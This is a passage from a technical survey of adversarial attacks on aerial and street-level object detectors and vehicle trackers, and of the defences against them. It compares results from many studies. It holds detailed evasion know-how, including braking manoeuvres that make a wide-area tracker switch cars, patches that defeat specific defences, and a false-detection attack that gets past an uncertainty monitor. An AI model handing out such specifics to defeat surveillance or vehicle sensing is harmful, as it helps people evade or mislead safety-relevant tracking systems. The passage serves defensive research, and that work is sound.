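In CARLA, movements calculated with full knowledge of SORT succeeded in all 300 pedestrian trials. The same movements succeeded in 45 to 93 per cent of trials against five other trackers, depending on the scene. When real people imitated the movements by eye, they succeeded in 0 to 45 per cent of trials. Ordinary crossing paths caused the same error in up to 20 per cent of cases, so part of that success was accidental. StrongSORT was the most resistant, with no exchanges except in one scene where the two people wore similar clothes.

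The vehicle tests used a roadside camera and two vehicles in adjacent lanes. In simulation, between 40 and 83 per cent of attempts succeeded. In 15 trials with real SUVs in a car park, OC-SORT made the error ten times, four other trackers each made it four to six times, and StrongSORT never did. Fifteen trials allow only a rough estimate, and there is no comparison with cars driving normally. The side view also helped the attack, because vehicles in adjacent lanes overlap in the image, whereas from above they stay at least a lane apart.

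That separation does not protect the single-vehicle WAMI filter. Suppose two cars are driving side by side, 7 pixels apart, and the detector finds both in every frame. Just after a detection, the tracked car starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. Two frames later it is 7.7 pixels behind its predicted position, while the other car is 7.5 pixels from that position. The filter takes the other car's detection, its next prediction falls within a pixel of that car, and it continues to follow it. If the tracked car brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, the filter stays with it by a margin of only a pixel or two.

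A tracker that followed both cars would avoid this error. The correct assignment has a total distance of about 8 pixels and the exchanged one about 20, so the condition above is far from met. Following every vehicle therefore helps even when the operator cares about only one. It helps less if the detector misses the neighbour or if the neighbour has no established track.

### Trackers that carry their own memory

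Some newer trackers use a transformer network instead of a separate detector and Kalman filter. The network represents each tracked object by a query, a list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and motion, and passes it from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks on these queries. One creates false tracks to use up the limited number of queries, so that real objects lose theirs. The other changes real objects' queries so that they no longer resemble their earlier versions.

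They tested five such trackers on MOT17 and MOT20, changing pixel values by up to 8 grey levels. The table compares HOTA under the more damaging of their two attacks with HOTA under the most damaging of three older attacks: the shifted box, F&F and Daedalus. Daedalus makes the detector output many small false boxes.

| Tracker | MOT17: clean | Older attack | New attack | MOT20: clean | Older attack | New attack |
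|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 55.1 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 69.6 | 44.5 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 52.8 | 45.5 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 |

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for conventional trackers are ineffective against these trackers. Their results support this in many cases for the shifted-box attack, but Daedalus did about as much damage as the new attacks to MOTRv2 on both datasets and to MOTR on MOT17. The new attacks have a clear advantage mainly against Samba and, in dense crowds, MeMOTR, both of which have extra long-term memory.

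Memory can also make the damage last longer. In one MOT17 sequence, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop every track, and it began to track people again only after about 15 clean frames. At street-level frame rates that is around a second or less. At 1.25 frames a second, 15 frames would take 12 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres. This assumes that recovery takes a fixed number of frames regardless of the time between them, which nobody has tested.

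Among the WAMI detectors, HM-Net is the closest to these query-based trackers. It also carries errors forward from frame to frame, but it has no fixed set of queries for an attack to exhaust. A query-based tracker for wide-area video would need many more queries than these pedestrian trackers. MOT20 has about 150 people per frame, while an average WPAFB test frame has about 900 moving vehicles, and a system that also follows parked vehicles would have more than twice as many to track.

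### Evidence from drone and satellite video

None of these studies tested its attack on VisDrone or UAVDT, two drone video datasets used for multi-object tracking. The available measurements on aerial video are for template trackers, which follow one object that an operator has marked. These trackers store an image of the target and search each new frame for the best match near its last position, so they do not need a vehicle detector.

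Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in Visual Object Tracking in Satellite Videos*, attacked template trackers from the SiamRPN family. They used the tracker's gradients to alter the area it searches and carried part of each change over to later frames. They tested five versions on the satellite video sets SatSOT and VISO, and three versions on the drone video set UAV123 and the ordinary video set OTB100. Success and precision are both scored from 0 to 1. Success measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, and precision measures how often its centre is close to the true centre.

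| Video | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatSOT (satellite) | 0.34–0.42 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.06–0.09 |
| VISO (satellite) | 0.31–0.37 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.06–0.09 |
| UAV123 (drone) | 0.60 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.05–0.08 |
| OTB100 (ordinary) | 0.64–0.67 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.04–0.08 |

The trackers lost the target almost completely in all four kinds of video, so an overhead view and small targets gave no protection against an attacker who could alter the pixels directly. Success scores fell by a slightly larger proportion in satellite video than in drone video. This does not prove that small targets are easier to attack, because an error of a few pixels can leave no overlap with a tiny box, and success in satellite video was already much lower without an attack.

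These results have little relevance to the WAMI chain. A template of a tiny grey car would match many nearby cars, and the car moves so far between frames that the tracker would have to search an area that often contains several of them. The WAMI filter has no template or search network for this attack to target. The results are more relevant to the steerable cameras that take close-ups of what a wide-area sensor has found, if those cameras track the target with a template.

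Drone trackers also face attacks through the camera hardware. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* simulates blur from sound waves that shake a camera's stabiliser and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. The simulated attacks lowered HOTA by 13 to 19 points for MOTR and by 5 to 14 points for the other four trackers. *Banshee* (2026) aims to make the tracker switch targets by applying sound to gimbal-stabilised cameras. Such an attack needs no access to the image data and no pattern on the vehicle. In a WAMI system, a shaking camera could also disturb the alignment between frames.

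## Defences that protect the detector

A defender can change the image before it reaches the detector, for example by compressing it or removing suspicious areas, or train the detector so that attacks have less effect. Some methods also guarantee, within stated limits, that an attack will fail. Researchers developed most of these defences on everyday photographs and have tested only a few on aerial images. The most informative aerial test is in *ARMOR*, which compares a new training method of the same name with several older defences on cars filmed from above a single street.

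### A comparison on one street

The researchers took 843 images from the side-street video by Du and colleagues, trained on the first 780 and tested on the last 63. A small training set is realistic because camera height and lighting differ between sites, and someone has to label the cars by hand. The detector was a YOLOv3 network pretrained on COWC, a collection of overhead car images.

The older defences include SHIELD, which compresses the image; randomized smoothing, which combines the detector's results on many noisy copies of the image; and a patch-removal method from *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Each defence was tested against two kinds of computed patch, pasted onto the car roofs. The transfer patch was computed using the detector before any training on the street, and the defence-aware patch was computed using a detector that had been through that training. Scores are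 the average confidence over all cars in the test images, and a detector usually reports a car when its confidence is 0.50 or more.

| Defence | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no training on this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on this street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.14–0.30 |
| SHIELD (compression) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14–0.30 |
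| PAD (patch removal) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The last column compares the defences under unequal attacks. The researchers computed one patch for the ordinarily trained detector and another for the ARMOR detector. They tested randomized smoothing, SHIELD and PAD with the patch made for the ordinarily trained detector, which did not account for the noise, the compression or the patch removal. This favours these three older defences, yet ARMOR still scored at least 0.32 higher. A patch computed to get past SHIELD or PAD might well lower their scores.

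Average confidence also does not show what share of the cars was detected. PAD's average of 0.48 under the transfer patch has a standard deviation of 0.38, which would be consistent with half the cars scoring 0.86 and half scoring 0.10. ARMOR's average of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20. If its scores follow a bell curve, about 27 per cent of the cars fall below 0.50 and disappear from the output. The paper does not report the actual shares or whether the low scores came in consecutive frames.

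Measured by average precision (AP), ARMOR performs only slightly better than ordinary training. Under the defence-aware patch, the ordinarily trained detector gave cars an average confidence of only 0.14, but its AP was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR, because the cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the image. An operator could have recovered most of them by setting a much lower threshold, with few added false detections. This would probably work only with a fixed camera, since the network had trained on 780 images of the same background. Over unfamiliar ground, a low threshold would let in more false detections, which can pull a track off course.

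### Compressing the image

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones heavily. This weakens perturbations that rely on differences between neighbouring pixels. SHIELD worked well against patches of random noise, which are full of fine detail, but against the transfer patch it raised the average confidence only from 0.36 to 0.42. A patch already has to be smooth to survive printing and a distant camera, so compression does little to weaken it.

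Compression might work better against faint noise over the whole image, but the street comparison did not test that kind of attack. In wide-area imagery, compression could do more harm than the attack. At half a metre per pixel, one compression block covers four metres, nearly a whole car, so the car itself is fine detail that compression can remove. Heavy rounding can also shift grey values by several levels, which could trigger Zhou and Maskell's background subtraction because it reacts to differences of more than 5 or 8.

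### Finding and removing patches

PAD, by Jing and colleagues, needs no training and no example of the patch. It uses two general properties of pasted or printed patches. A patch has little to do with the scene around it, and its image quality differs from the rest of the picture because it was produced separately. PAD masks the areas that stand out in both respects, and a general segmentation network can refine their outlines.

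In one street image, PAD with this refinement found only one of two patches. *ARMOR* suggests that the missed patch was too smooth to stand out, and that other odd-looking areas, such as a construction site, made it seem normal. The detector also missed the car whose patch PAD had masked. Masking a roof patch removes the attacker's pattern, but the mask hides as much of the car as the patch did. Two other patch finders, Jedi and SAC, gave similar results.

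*A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* (2022) fills the hole in. It starts from colour. At the edge of a natural object, the red, green and blue values usually change together, whereas in a colourful patch they change separately. If $g_R$, $g_G$ and $g_B$ measure how sharply each colour changes at a pixel, the method computes

$$g=|g_R-g_G|+|g_G-g_B|+|g_B-g_R|$$

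and marks the areas where $g$ is high. An inpainting network then paints over them, using the surrounding pixels as a guide. The repair is never perfect, so the researchers also trained the detector on images with random rectangles erased from the targets.

The defence was tested on satellite images of tanks, with 900 for training and 100 for testing. A patch covering the top of each tank reduced recall to zero for both YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. The defence restored YOLOv3's recall to 75.7 per cent, against 76.9 without an attack, and YOLOv4's to 96.3 per cent, against 98.1. Patches placed beside the tanks gave almost the same result.

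No other aerial defence discussed here recovers so much, but the method depends on the patch being colourful. The researchers computed their patches against the detectors, not against the patch finder. They argue that a patch has to be conspicuous to work from above, but a patch can work without being colourful. One of Van Etten's black-and-white patches hid vehicles better than any of his coloured ones. In a black-and-white pattern the three colours change by identical amounts, so $g$ is zero everywhere. On greyscale video such as WPAFB 2009, the formula gives zero for the entire image. The method also discards marked areas of fewer than 20 pixels, and a roof patch in that video covers about four.

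Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, use one small network for drones to both find the patch and repair the image. They pasted photographs of ordinary textures onto vehicles in VisDrone images and trained the network to reproduce the original picture. The network never trains on an adversarial patch and needs no information about the detector, so the operator can replace the detector without retraining the defence. It adds about 4 per cent to the processing time.

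Tests of the repair used seven detectors and patches covering a fifth of each vehicle's bounding box. The table gives the average attack success rate, roughly the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors miss under attack.

| Patch | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 53% | about 46% |
| Random noise | 55% | about 43% |
| Computed for the detector | 84% | 59% |

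After the repair, a computed patch is about as effective as an untreated grey one. The repair removes much of the adversarial effect but recovers little of what the patch covers. Pathak and colleagues trained a similar network to mask patches instead of restoring the image underneath, and conclude that masking alone is not enough.

The attacker in these tests knew the detector but not the repair network. Pathak and colleagues expect the defence to miss patterns unlike the textures it was trained on, and they give no score for patch-free images that went through the repair network. They also tested printed patches on 1:50 toy cars, but they show only one successful example and report no success rate.

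### Reporting the patch instead of removing it

An operator can also run a second detector trained to detect only patches. Van Etten trained one that found most of his patches but did badly on two black-and-white ones. He made most of the patches partly transparent, in part to make them harder to spot, but he computed them only to cause errors in the vehicle detector, so the test included no defence-aware attack.

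For tracking, finding a roof patch may be nearly as good as finding the vehicle, because the two move together. But if the system treats every patch as a vehicle, anyone can create a false detection by leaving a printed sheet on the ground. It would be safer to have a human or a close-up camera check patch detections before they enter a track.

Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, trained one network to detect both objects and adversarial patches. They added "patch" as an extra class to the largest YOLOv5 network and trained it on everyday photographs mixed with VisDrone images that contained patches. They kept 80 per cent of each training batch clean to preserve accuracy on images without patches. In a flight simulator, where a vehicle had to follow a target by camera, the new network detected patched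 targets with an AP of 71 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary but much smaller YOLOv5 network. The new network ran at 18 frames a second.

The attack in that simulator is called "adaptive" because the patch moves and changes size with the target. The patches were made using ordinary YOLOv5 networks, so the attack was not designed to defeat the defence. The new network also missed patches computed on other image collections, and its accuracy fell sharply when the patch grew from 30 to 50 per cent of the target's box. Gu and colleagues show in a few example images that older removal methods can hide the vehicle along with the patch. One of these methods, *PatchZero* (2023), repaints the patch with average pixel values. Its aerial test used images with one label for the whole scene, so it did not measure vehicle detection.

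The most systematic test outside aerial imagery, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence substantially bypassed existing methods, though defences with complex or random components held up better. A defence's accuracy in finding patches was also a poor guide to how well it protected the object. The ability of PAD or Van Etten's detector to locate patches is therefore weak evidence of how many vehicles a tracker would receive.

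### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $J$ for the loss and $\Delta$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey, lists the extra computation and a loss of accuracy on unaltered images as the method's main drawbacks. In general object detection, *PBCAT* (2025) reports 29.7 per cent better detection accuracy than earlier defences under one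 attack that covers an object with a computed texture.

There is little evidence on adversarial training with aerial images. *ARMOR* reports that adversarial training on the side-street images was highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, but gives no scores. The dataset has only 780 images from one street, so the result is better evidence about small training sets than about the method. *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023) reports that Edwards and Rawat had some success with adversarial training on aerial infrared images. Gu and colleagues train their network with a variant that needs less computation, because the patches in the training images are computed beforehand and do not change as the network learns to resist them.

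### Training on random patches and blacked-out backgrounds

ARMOR replaces the expensive search for the worst patch with random noise. Its training has three phases:

1. The detector trains on the street images in the ordinary way.
2. The program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random noise in the middle of each car, with new noise in every pass through the data. The detector has to recognise the car from the car itself, even with part of the roof covered.
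3. The program mixes the blacked-out images with the originals. After the second phase, the detector tends to report anything that is not black as a car, and the original backgrounds correct this.

The method requires no extra labelling because it uses the labelled boxes that already exist for ordinary training. The researchers also made ten copies of each image with simulated weather, as they did for the other trained defences. They added the steps one at a time to see what each contributes.

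| Training | Confidence, no patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| The same, then black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The same, then mixed images, no phase with only black backgrounds | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
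| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Black backgrounds account for most of the gain in confidence, but without the third phase they cause so many false detections that AP drops to 0.30. Skipping the second phase is simpler and gives slightly better scores on clean images and under the transfer patch. It does worse only when the attacker knows the defence. Simulated weather, which is unrelated to patches, raises AP the most, from 0.27 to 0.95, so an operator with limited time should probably start with it.

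The paper attributes ARMOR's success to the network learning a more compact set of features tied to the car. The measurements support this explanation only weakly, because the estimated number of independent dimensions in the network's features fell from 1.74 to 1.64, while the spread within each network was more than 0.5.

#### Stronger attacks on ARMOR

The score of 0.62 depends on how hard the attacker searched. That search started from the transfer patch, which turned out to be a poor starting point against ARMOR. The researchers then changed one part of the attack at a time:

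| Change to the defence-aware attack | ARMOR's average confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Different optimiser | 0.66 |
| Computed on the original images only | 0.57 |
| Different form of the confidence score | 0.57 |
| Lowers the average score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
| Starts from random noise | 0.48 |

The last change lowers the average to just below the usual threshold of 0.50, so perhaps half the cars would go undetected. The paper reports no attack that combines the successful changes, and such an attack could well lower the average further. ARMOR still did better here than the older defences did against the original, weaker attack.

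Strips on the ground around the car had less effect. Average detection confidence was 0.78 with ARMOR and between 0.21 and 0.66 with the other defences. The strips were transfer patches, computed without knowledge of the defence. The researchers did not attempt to compute strips with that knowledge, which would have taken over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch.

#### Other cameras, networks and moving cars

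Further tests compared ARMOR with ordinary training on the site's images. All but one used transfer patches.

| Test | Ordinary training, no patch | With patch | ARMOR, no patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| The same, defence-aware patch | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, with a patch computed on YOLOv3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
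| Printed patch, side street | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Printed patch, moving toy cars | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The drone moved over a crowded car park, so the gain does not depend on a fixed background. The dataset was again small, with 541 images. In simulated bad weather, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.61 under the transfer patch and 0.54 under the defence-aware patch, while ordinary training gave about 0.35 under both.

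YOLOv11n is a recent detector whose small size makes it attractive for drones. It has about 3 million parameters, a twentieth as many as YOLOv3. The patch was not computed for YOLOv11n, and even the ordinarily trained version stayed above 0.50 on average. These results show that ARMOR's training works on a small network, but they are weak evidence of how well that network would resist a patch computed for it.

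The printed patch lowered the ordinarily trained detector's score to 0.38, about as far as the digital transfer patch had, while ARMOR still scored 0.75. This is good evidence that ARMOR works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The paper reports no results for a printed version of the defence-aware patch.

Motion blur made ARMOR less reliable than ordinary training, even when the cars carried no patch. The researchers tested this by filming three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a confined space was too dangerous. ARMOR's average confidence on unpatched cars was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with an average of 0.95 for ordinary training. If the scores were normally distributed, ARMOR would miss nearly 30 per cent of unpatched moving cars, while ordinary training would miss almost none. The researchers suspect that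 ARMOR relies so heavily on a car's own appearance that it fails to recognise cars that look blurred. Adding blurred cars to the training images is an obvious remedy, but the paper does not test it. For now, an operator who mainly tracks moving traffic could miss more vehicles by using ARMOR than attackers would cause them to miss without it.

### Defences that come with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing takes the median of the results from its noisy copies, and the noise limits how far a small change to the image can shift that median. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has an L2 size of $\epsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

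$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma=0.25$ and a change of $\epsilon=0.1$, the median stays between the 34th and 66th percentiles. If all the results in that range place the car in nearly the same position, the attack cannot hide it.

A patch changes the image far too much for this guarantee to be useful. A roof patch of eight by six pixels has 144 colour values, and shifting each by 0.3 gives $\epsilon=0.3\times\sqrt{144}=3.6$. The ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is then over 14, which puts the two percentiles at practically 0 and 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Faint noise over a whole image is also too large a change, because shifting every value of a 640×640 colour image by 8 grey levels gives an L2 size of about 35.

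The street comparison is consistent with this. Randomized smoothing scored 0.31 under the transfer patch, slightly below ordinary training without smoothing. Even a patch of random noise lowered its average confidence to 0.46, whereas the other defences kept roughly 0.78 to 0.90. Smoothing can also require thousands of detector runs per frame. Zhu and colleagues' small YOLOv8 network took 4.87 seconds on a gigapixel-scale image, so a thousand noisy copies would take 81 minutes.

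The small windows in the WAMI chain would need less noise than larger inputs, because the classification network receives only 1,764 values at a time, but the noise would still hide many cars. Changing each value by one grey level gives an L2 size of 42. To keep the median between the 16th and 84th percentiles, the noise would need a standard deviation of 42 grey levels, which is more than the contrast between many cars and the road.

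*ObjectSeeker* (2022) can guarantee that certain objects will be detected despite an adversarial patch. It draws a vertical or horizontal line through the image, masks everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this for many lines. Some of the masks cover the whole patch, whatever its pattern, and leave part of the object visible. The program then combines the boxes from all the masked images and removes duplicates. A separate calculation identifies the objects that the program is certain to detect under any patch within the stated limits, even if the attacker knows the method.

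Nobody appears to have tested ObjectSeeker on vehicles seen from the air, and it is a poor fit for three reasons. According to *ARMOR*, it breaks down with several patches or large ones, and in a street with patched cars on both sides of the target, no single line can mask them all without masking the target too. A mask that just covers a roof patch leaves only the bonnet or the boot visible, which in wide-area imagery is three or four pixels long. Its guarantee covers only attacks that hide vehicles, and because it collects boxes from many versions of the image, a patch that creates a false vehicle has many chances to succeed.

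Gu and colleagues also report a "provable" accuracy of 74.6 per cent on their patched images. They define this as the share of results that are mathematically certain to stay correct, but they describe no calculation that would establish it, and the figure appears to be ordinary accuracy under the patches they tried. Their network missed patches from other image collections, which a true guarantee for every patch of a given size would have covered.

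### False vehicles, faint noise and tiny cars

The aerial tests of single defences described above all concern patches meant to hide vehicles or confuse their class. None of them tested attacks that create a false vehicle at a chosen spot or add faint noise to the whole image, so the results may not carry over to those attacks. Training a detector to find cars under a patch makes it more likely to report a car on partial evidence, which could make false vehicles easier to create. The blacked-out backgrounds had this side effect until the third phase of training corrected it, but that correction used unaltered backgrounds rather than ones an attacker had prepared.

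A second type of sensor could help against all these attacks if it failed independently of the first. Chen and Chu propose combining visible-light, infrared and radar detections, with weights that depend on the weather, and sending likely targets to a human. In ten trials, visible light alone found the target five times, infrared six, radar eight and the combination nine. But they ran the trials in a wargame, with no real detector or attack, and drew each sensor's success rate at random, mostly from values around the 45 per cent they required. Averaging such numbers reduces their variation, so the combination was bound to look reliable.

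The targets in these studies are also much larger than cars in wide-area imagery. Pathak and colleagues removed every vehicle that filled less than 0.1 per cent of the image, or about 410 pixels (roughly 20 by 20) at their detectors' input size. A car in the images Zhou and Maskell used covers fewer than 100 pixels. At that size, a patch finder has almost nothing to examine, and a repair network would have to redraw most of the car.

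ARMOR's second phase, which blacks out everything except the car, would also conflict with detection by motion, because the WAMI classification network recognises a moving car partly by the empty road in earlier frames. Random patches alone would be easier to adopt, but on a car this small they amount to changing two or three pixels in each direction.

Adversarial training may be the better candidate there. Each input is only 21×21 pixels over four frames, so searching for the worst change takes little computation. Zhou and Maskell trained on 2.5 million examples, so the shortage of data that hampered adversarial training in the side street would not be a problem. The training could include changes that hide a car and changes that create one. But it would protect only the classification network, which never receives a car that background subtraction fails to propose.

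## Defences that use the tracker and the time sequence

The tracker receives only a list of positions, so a check at this stage works the same way however the attacker made a detection disappear. Huang and colleagues added two such defences to the WAMI tracker. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the Kalman filter's uncertainty grows. Extra Kalman filters follow the cars around the target to keep the target's filter from using their detections by mistake. They tested both defences in the scene with 17 possible tracks.

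### An alarm for growing uncertainty

The monitor adds up the filter's two position variances after each frame. If $\tau_k$ is that sum after frame $k$, the alarm goes off when

$$\tau_k>\tau_{k-1}.$$

If an attacker hides every detection in the gate, the filter skips its correction and $\tau$ must rise, which triggers the alarm in the same frame.

With the published settings, $\tau$ is about 33 square pixels in a settled track and rises to 100 after one miss, 253 after two and 529 after three. After a single miss, it falls back to 33.3 within three detections, then rises by 0.3 per cent before it settles. Under the strict rule, this rise would trigger another alarm, so a working monitor needs a small tolerance.

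Huang and colleagues show that the uncertainty curve stays smooth for a track without an attack and spikes for one under attack. They limit this result to sparse traffic, because in dense traffic there is usually another car inside the gate. If the attacker hides the target but leaves one neighbour visible in the gate, the filter takes the neighbour and $\tau$ stays normal, since any accepted detection lowers it equally. In dense traffic, the monitor therefore misses this attack but catches one that empties the gate, which takes more effort because the attacker must hide the neighbour too.

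### Alarms without an attacker

Bridges, trees, stops at traffic lights and poorly aligned frames also cause misses. The monitor reacts to these misses as it does to an attack, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often such false alarms would occur.

Suppose the detector misses a moving car in 11 per cent of frames, a figure roughly estimated from its published recall. Suppose also that the misses are random and no other car is in the gate. The table shows what happens if the alarm waits for one, two or three misses in a row.

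| Misses needed | Time since last detection | False alarms per hour for one car | 20-frame tracks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 s | about 440 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 s | about 48 | 19% |
| 3 | 2.4 s | about 5 | 2% |

The published rule needs only one miss to set off the alarm, so nearly every ordinary track would do so. Real misses come in clusters, so the true rate is probably lower in the first row and higher in the last. The recall figure also excludes stationary cars, so every stop at a junction would add an alarm.

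Waiting for three misses before raising the alarm makes it usable, but lets the attacker cause two misses without triggering it. In slow traffic, that can be enough for the track to move to the car behind.

False alarms caused by poor alignment should be easy to recognise because poor alignment, unlike an attack on one vehicle, affects many cars in the same frame. A detector that also finds stationary cars would remove most of the alarms at traffic lights.

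### Tracking the neighbours as well

The joint Kalman filters deal with the case that the monitor overlooks. One filter follows the target, and others follow the vehicles close to it. In each frame the software does the following:

1. It predicts a position for every track and calculates how likely each detection is under each prediction.
2. It sorts all these pairs from most to least likely and accepts them in that order. Each track gets at most one detection, each detection goes to at most one track, and the detection has to lie inside the track's gate.
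3. It corrects every filter that received a detection. The others keep their predictions.
4. It looks at unclaimed detections near the target. If one lies within a set distance of an unclaimed detection from the previous frame, the software starts a new track there and uses the displacement between the two as its velocity. Otherwise it stores the detection for the next frame.
5. It deletes neighbouring tracks that have moved far from the target.

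In the earlier example, two cars are side by side, 7 pixels apart. When the detector misses the target, the tracker matches the neighbour's detection to the neighbour's own filter first, because that filter has predicted the neighbour's position. The target's filter receives no detection and continues along its predicted path until the detector finds the target again.

The likelihood in step 1 is better for this purpose than the Mahalanobis distance that the single filter uses for its gate. If $d$ is the distance between detection and prediction and $S$ the expected variance, the likelihood is

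$$\frac{1}{2\pi S}\,e^{-d^2/2S}.$$

A filter that has missed detections has a larger $S$, which lowers the peak of this curve. In the example, the likelihood under the neighbour's filter is 1.4 times that under the target's filter at the first miss and 2.4 times at the second. Using the Mahalanobis distance would have the opposite effect, because dividing by a larger variance makes the wrong car seem closer.

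The joint filters also make the monitor more useful in traffic. The target's filter can no longer use the neighbour's detection, so its uncertainty grows when the target is missed, even on a crowded road. However, ordinary misses in traffic, which the neighbour's detection used to mask, now set off the alarm too.

A car that has just come close to the target has no filter yet. It needs unclaimed detections in two frames to get one, and until then the target's filter can take the car's detection. The distance limit in step 4 is also hard to choose. It has to exceed 22 pixels to cover a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour, but cars in slow traffic may be only 24 pixels apart. With a slightly larger limit, the software could link two different cars and start a track with the wrong velocity.

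### What the infinite cost means

Huang and colleagues repeated the search for attacks on frames 6, 7 and 8 with both defences in place, and only the original track remained. The smallest perturbation that makes the tracker fail had previously measured 6.81. They now report it as infinite because the search found no successful attack to measure.

In this result, an attack that triggers an alarm counts as prevented. The search removes any track with a frame where the filter lacks a detection, because the monitor would have reported the missing detection. An operator who gets the alarm still has to find the car again, and may have to sort that alarm from many false ones. The result also covers only one car in one scene, with three attacked frames.

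It also covers only attacks that hide vehicles. The attack that replaces the car's detection with a false one 10 pixels to the side, two frames in a row, would get past both defences. The car's filter accepts a detection in both frames, so the monitor raises no alarm, and nothing would cause a neighbouring filter to match the false detection.

The resilience figures did not change. The smallest peak deviation among the lost tracks is still 53.65 pixels, and the largest from which a track recovered is still 30.51. This is odd, because with no successful attacks, the first figure should be infinite as well. Huang and colleagues keep the old figures because the defences do not help a tracker that is already following the wrong car, since its filter has by then lost the original car's history. The joint filters may start a new track for the original car when it reappears, but nothing identifies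 that track as the target.

The joint filters worked very well when the vehicle drove straight and less well on bends, because every filter predicts a straight path. In the example with two cars 7 pixels apart, the neighbour's filter is the better match only if its prediction is off by less than about 3.5 pixels in the target's direction. A car that enters a corner with a radius of 8 metres at 25 kilometres an hour is nearly 4 pixels from its predicted position after one frame. The target's prediction is wrong too, and the error grows with each missed detection.

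### Motion that does not fit the object

Other checks compare how an object moves with the class the detector assigns it. PercepGuard, from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), uses a recurrent network to classify an object from only the position and size of its bounding box over time. The system raises an alarm if the detector's class is different. A patch may make the detector classify a car as a person, but the car's box is still wide and moves like a car's.

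VOGUES, by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), checks whether a person's body parts are where the tracker has placed the person, and whether they move naturally. Its developers report that an attack designed with knowledge of the defence needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested both checks again on video from drones that follow a person. The attacker holds an umbrella with a computed pattern that makes the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flies closer. The defence-aware version also gives the box a human shape and imitates a human pose. The table includes a similar check for boats and one for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. All figures are alarm rates.

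| Check | Test data | No attack | Ordinary attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Dashcam video | 5% | over 99% | 86–99% |
| PercepGuard | Drone video of people | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Drone video of people | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |
| Closing speed of boats | Recorded ship tracks, simulated attacks | 4.3% | 94–95% | 27% |
| Successive lidar frames | Lidar data with false cars | not given | 98% | not tested |

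PercepGuard did well against its own developers' defence-aware attack but failed almost completely against Xie and colleagues' attack. The two attacks had different aims. The developers' attack, on the road, had to make a wide, fast box pass for a pedestrian's. In Xie and colleagues' attack, the person with the umbrella really was a pedestrian and only had to keep the box the right shape.

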